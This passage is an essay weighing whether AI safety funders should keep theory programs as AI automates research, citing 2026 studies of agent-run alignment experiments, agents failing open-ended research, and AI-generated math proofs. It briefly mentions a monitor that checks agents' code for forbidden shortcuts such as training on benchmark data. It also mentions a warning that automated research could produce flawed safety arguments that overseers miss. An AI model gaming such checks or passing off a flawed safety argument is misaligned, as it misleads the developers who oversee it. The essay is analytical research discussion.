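Another commenter thought the most important things to prepare were a way to check an approach, so that people can hand it over, and evidence about whether it will work. This seems right, and it limits what Nesov's argument can justify. A theorist with two years left could write down the open problems, the failed attempts and how to recognize a solution. That would probably help a future AI researcher more than another theorem would, and it might not take many people.

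### AI labor in safety experiments

Critics of speculative programs assume that safety experiments need more people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

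For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. A separate monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score, and tried again. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

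For each benchmark, the score was:

**Share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)**

If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark didn't improve. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

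For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always to longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each to develop a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

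Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Neither figure includes the cost of computing power used for training.

The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The humans had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability, which left the agents little to beat. Chen and Kirchner also list Anthropic, the model's maker, as an affiliation.

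In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. But the agents mostly refined established techniques, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. An experienced person's guidance may matter more when there is no obvious starting point in the literature.

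Employers most wanted this kind of work from Iterators in 2024, and a retrained theorist would probably do a lot of it. If agents can do it for a few dollars an hour, much less of her output would add to what would get done without her.

### Where the agents failed

The same model did much worse when nobody could give it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's data has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional computing power for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

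The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their model credits left.

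Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same problems. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge this as a possible bias. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction is a problem for Nesov's defenders too, since outsiders can't always direct the AI models that are best at research.

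The two experiments are consistent because they gave agents different kinds of task. Chen's agents had to improve their score on a metric that people had chosen, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. Many alignment questions are of the second kind, such as whether a test for deception would still work on a model that had information about the test.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how automated research could produce a convincing safety argument with errors that neither people nor AI agents spot. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned system, even if the AI doing the research did not intend to deceive them. More experiments run by AI would therefore increase the need for people who can tell when a result is wrong.

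### AI labor in mathematics

AI may also replace a theorist's work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The model produced about nine families of results for every hundred problems, so it failed on most of them. But the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and the model could attempt far more problems than any mathematician.

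Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that some of the results were quickly found to be flawed. A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

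Only about 42% of OpenAI's main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

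Even a Lean proof needs human checking. The computer confirms that the code proves the statement it contains, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

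Translating a proof into Lean can also be a huge job. Epoch AI gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of code to formalize, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalized yet.

Despite these problems, the release suggests that AI could soon do much of the proving in alignment theory. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof, which gives the AI a clear signal of success. This is one reason Resolution is investing in theory.

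However, mathematicians had already stated many of OpenAI's problems precisely, whereas much of agent foundations is working out what to prove. Lean could check a theorem about the definition of alignment that Vanessa Kosoy is looking for, but it couldn't check whether that definition captures what people want from AI. A proof about an idealized agent could also be correct and still give developers no information about the system they have built.

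AI may get better at choosing problems too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model was posing problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to a magazine's question about this.

### What remains scarce

The effect on speculative programs depends on which human labor AI replaces. The table shows several possibilities, using invented values for a theorist's relative output in experiments (*s*), the share of that output that is additional (*a*) and the value of a year of her theory (*v*). In every row, she has a 40% chance of moving to empirical work if her program closes.

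| Labor that AI replaces | s | a | Break-even value | v | Funder's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Keep program |
| Mostly experimental | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Keep program |
| Mostly theoretical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Close program |
| Both, and her judgment transfers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.20 | Close program |
| Both, but her judgment doesn't transfer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Keep program |

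If AI replaces mostly experimental labor, one more person running experiments adds little, so there is less reason to move theorists. But there would be more reason to redirect the money spent on their salaries, because it could pay for AI agents to run experiments. At $4 an hour per agent, $200,000 would keep nearly six agents running around the clock for a year, excluding the cost of computing power for training.

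If AI mostly replaces theoretical labor, proofs will take less human effort and a theorist's proofs will be worth less. A program that once needed five people to answer its questions might need only one to choose them. But if AI tripled the program's speed, fifteen years of work would take five, and a program that had seemed too slow could finish in time to be useful. Critics would then have a better case for shrinking a program than for closing it.

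If AI replaces both kinds of labor, the scarce skill is judgment about which problems are worthwhile, whether an experiment is bad, and when to start again. The evidence from 2026 fits this case best, although human direction didn't help Chen's agents. A theorist who has thought for years about how alignment methods fail might be good at supervising AI experiments even if she has never written training code.

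The table shows how much depends on whether her judgment transfers. Research on scientists who change subject gives some reason to doubt that it does, because much of what they leave behind is expertise in a particular area. Kirgis's reviewers were also experts on the exact questions they judged. Nobody has tested whether alignment theorists can spot bad empirical work as well as experimenters can. A fairly easy test would be to give both groups a set of AI-written papers with known flaws.

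Her judgment might also become more valuable in theoretical research. If directing AI proofs made her five times as useful there, *v* would rise to 1 and she should stay, even if her judgment transferred well.

AI labor could also shorten retraining. In the two-year example, if agents handled the engineering and a theorist could switch in three months instead of a year, she would have 1.75 useful years left, and the break-even value of her theory would rise from 0.25 to 0.44. That would greatly weaken one of the defenders' better arguments, that theorists lack the practical skills for experiments.

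Irving expects AI to improve at tasks that need judgment less than a few years after it masters tasks that are easy to check. If he is right, a theorist who retrains to supervise AI agents may not do that job for long.

### Moving to government instead

The best alternative to theory may be work in government or at a nonprofit, rather than experiments. In the same interview with Tom Reed, Irving argued that some safety researchers should leave AI companies for such jobs. He thinks one more safety researcher adds less at these companies than elsewhere because they already have many. If a researcher leaves, her colleagues will probably pick up some of her work.

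He thinks researchers resist this conclusion because each sees themselves as the only person pursuing a particular agenda. He would like them to see themselves as people who know a lot about AI safety and could advise on many issues. Governments can bring together technical research, national security and policy in a way that companies can't, and other governments are more likely to listen to a government than to a company. His claim is about the next few people to move, and he said it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left the companies.

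Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, so he knows these jobs better than most people. He left the institute for family reasons and now runs a nonprofit that was hiring when the interview appeared, which gives him an interest in persuading researchers to leave companies. He gave no estimate of how much more a researcher achieves in government.

His argument is a problem for critics who want theorists to join the safety teams at AI companies, where he thinks an extra person adds least. But it doesn't show that theorists should stay where they are. A senior theorist might find it easier to advise a government than to learn to run experiments, and Irving said the AI Security Institute has much more trouble hiring senior researchers than talented junior ones.

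Government work could therefore increase what AI safety loses when people choose theory, even if AI made human experimenters less useful. In the earlier example of ten theorists, AI safety lost 0.5 researcher-years a year to their programs, and two of the ten would otherwise have worked outside the field. If one of those two would instead have joined a government team, where her work was worth as much as an established empirical researcher's, the loss would triple to 1.5 researcher-years a year.
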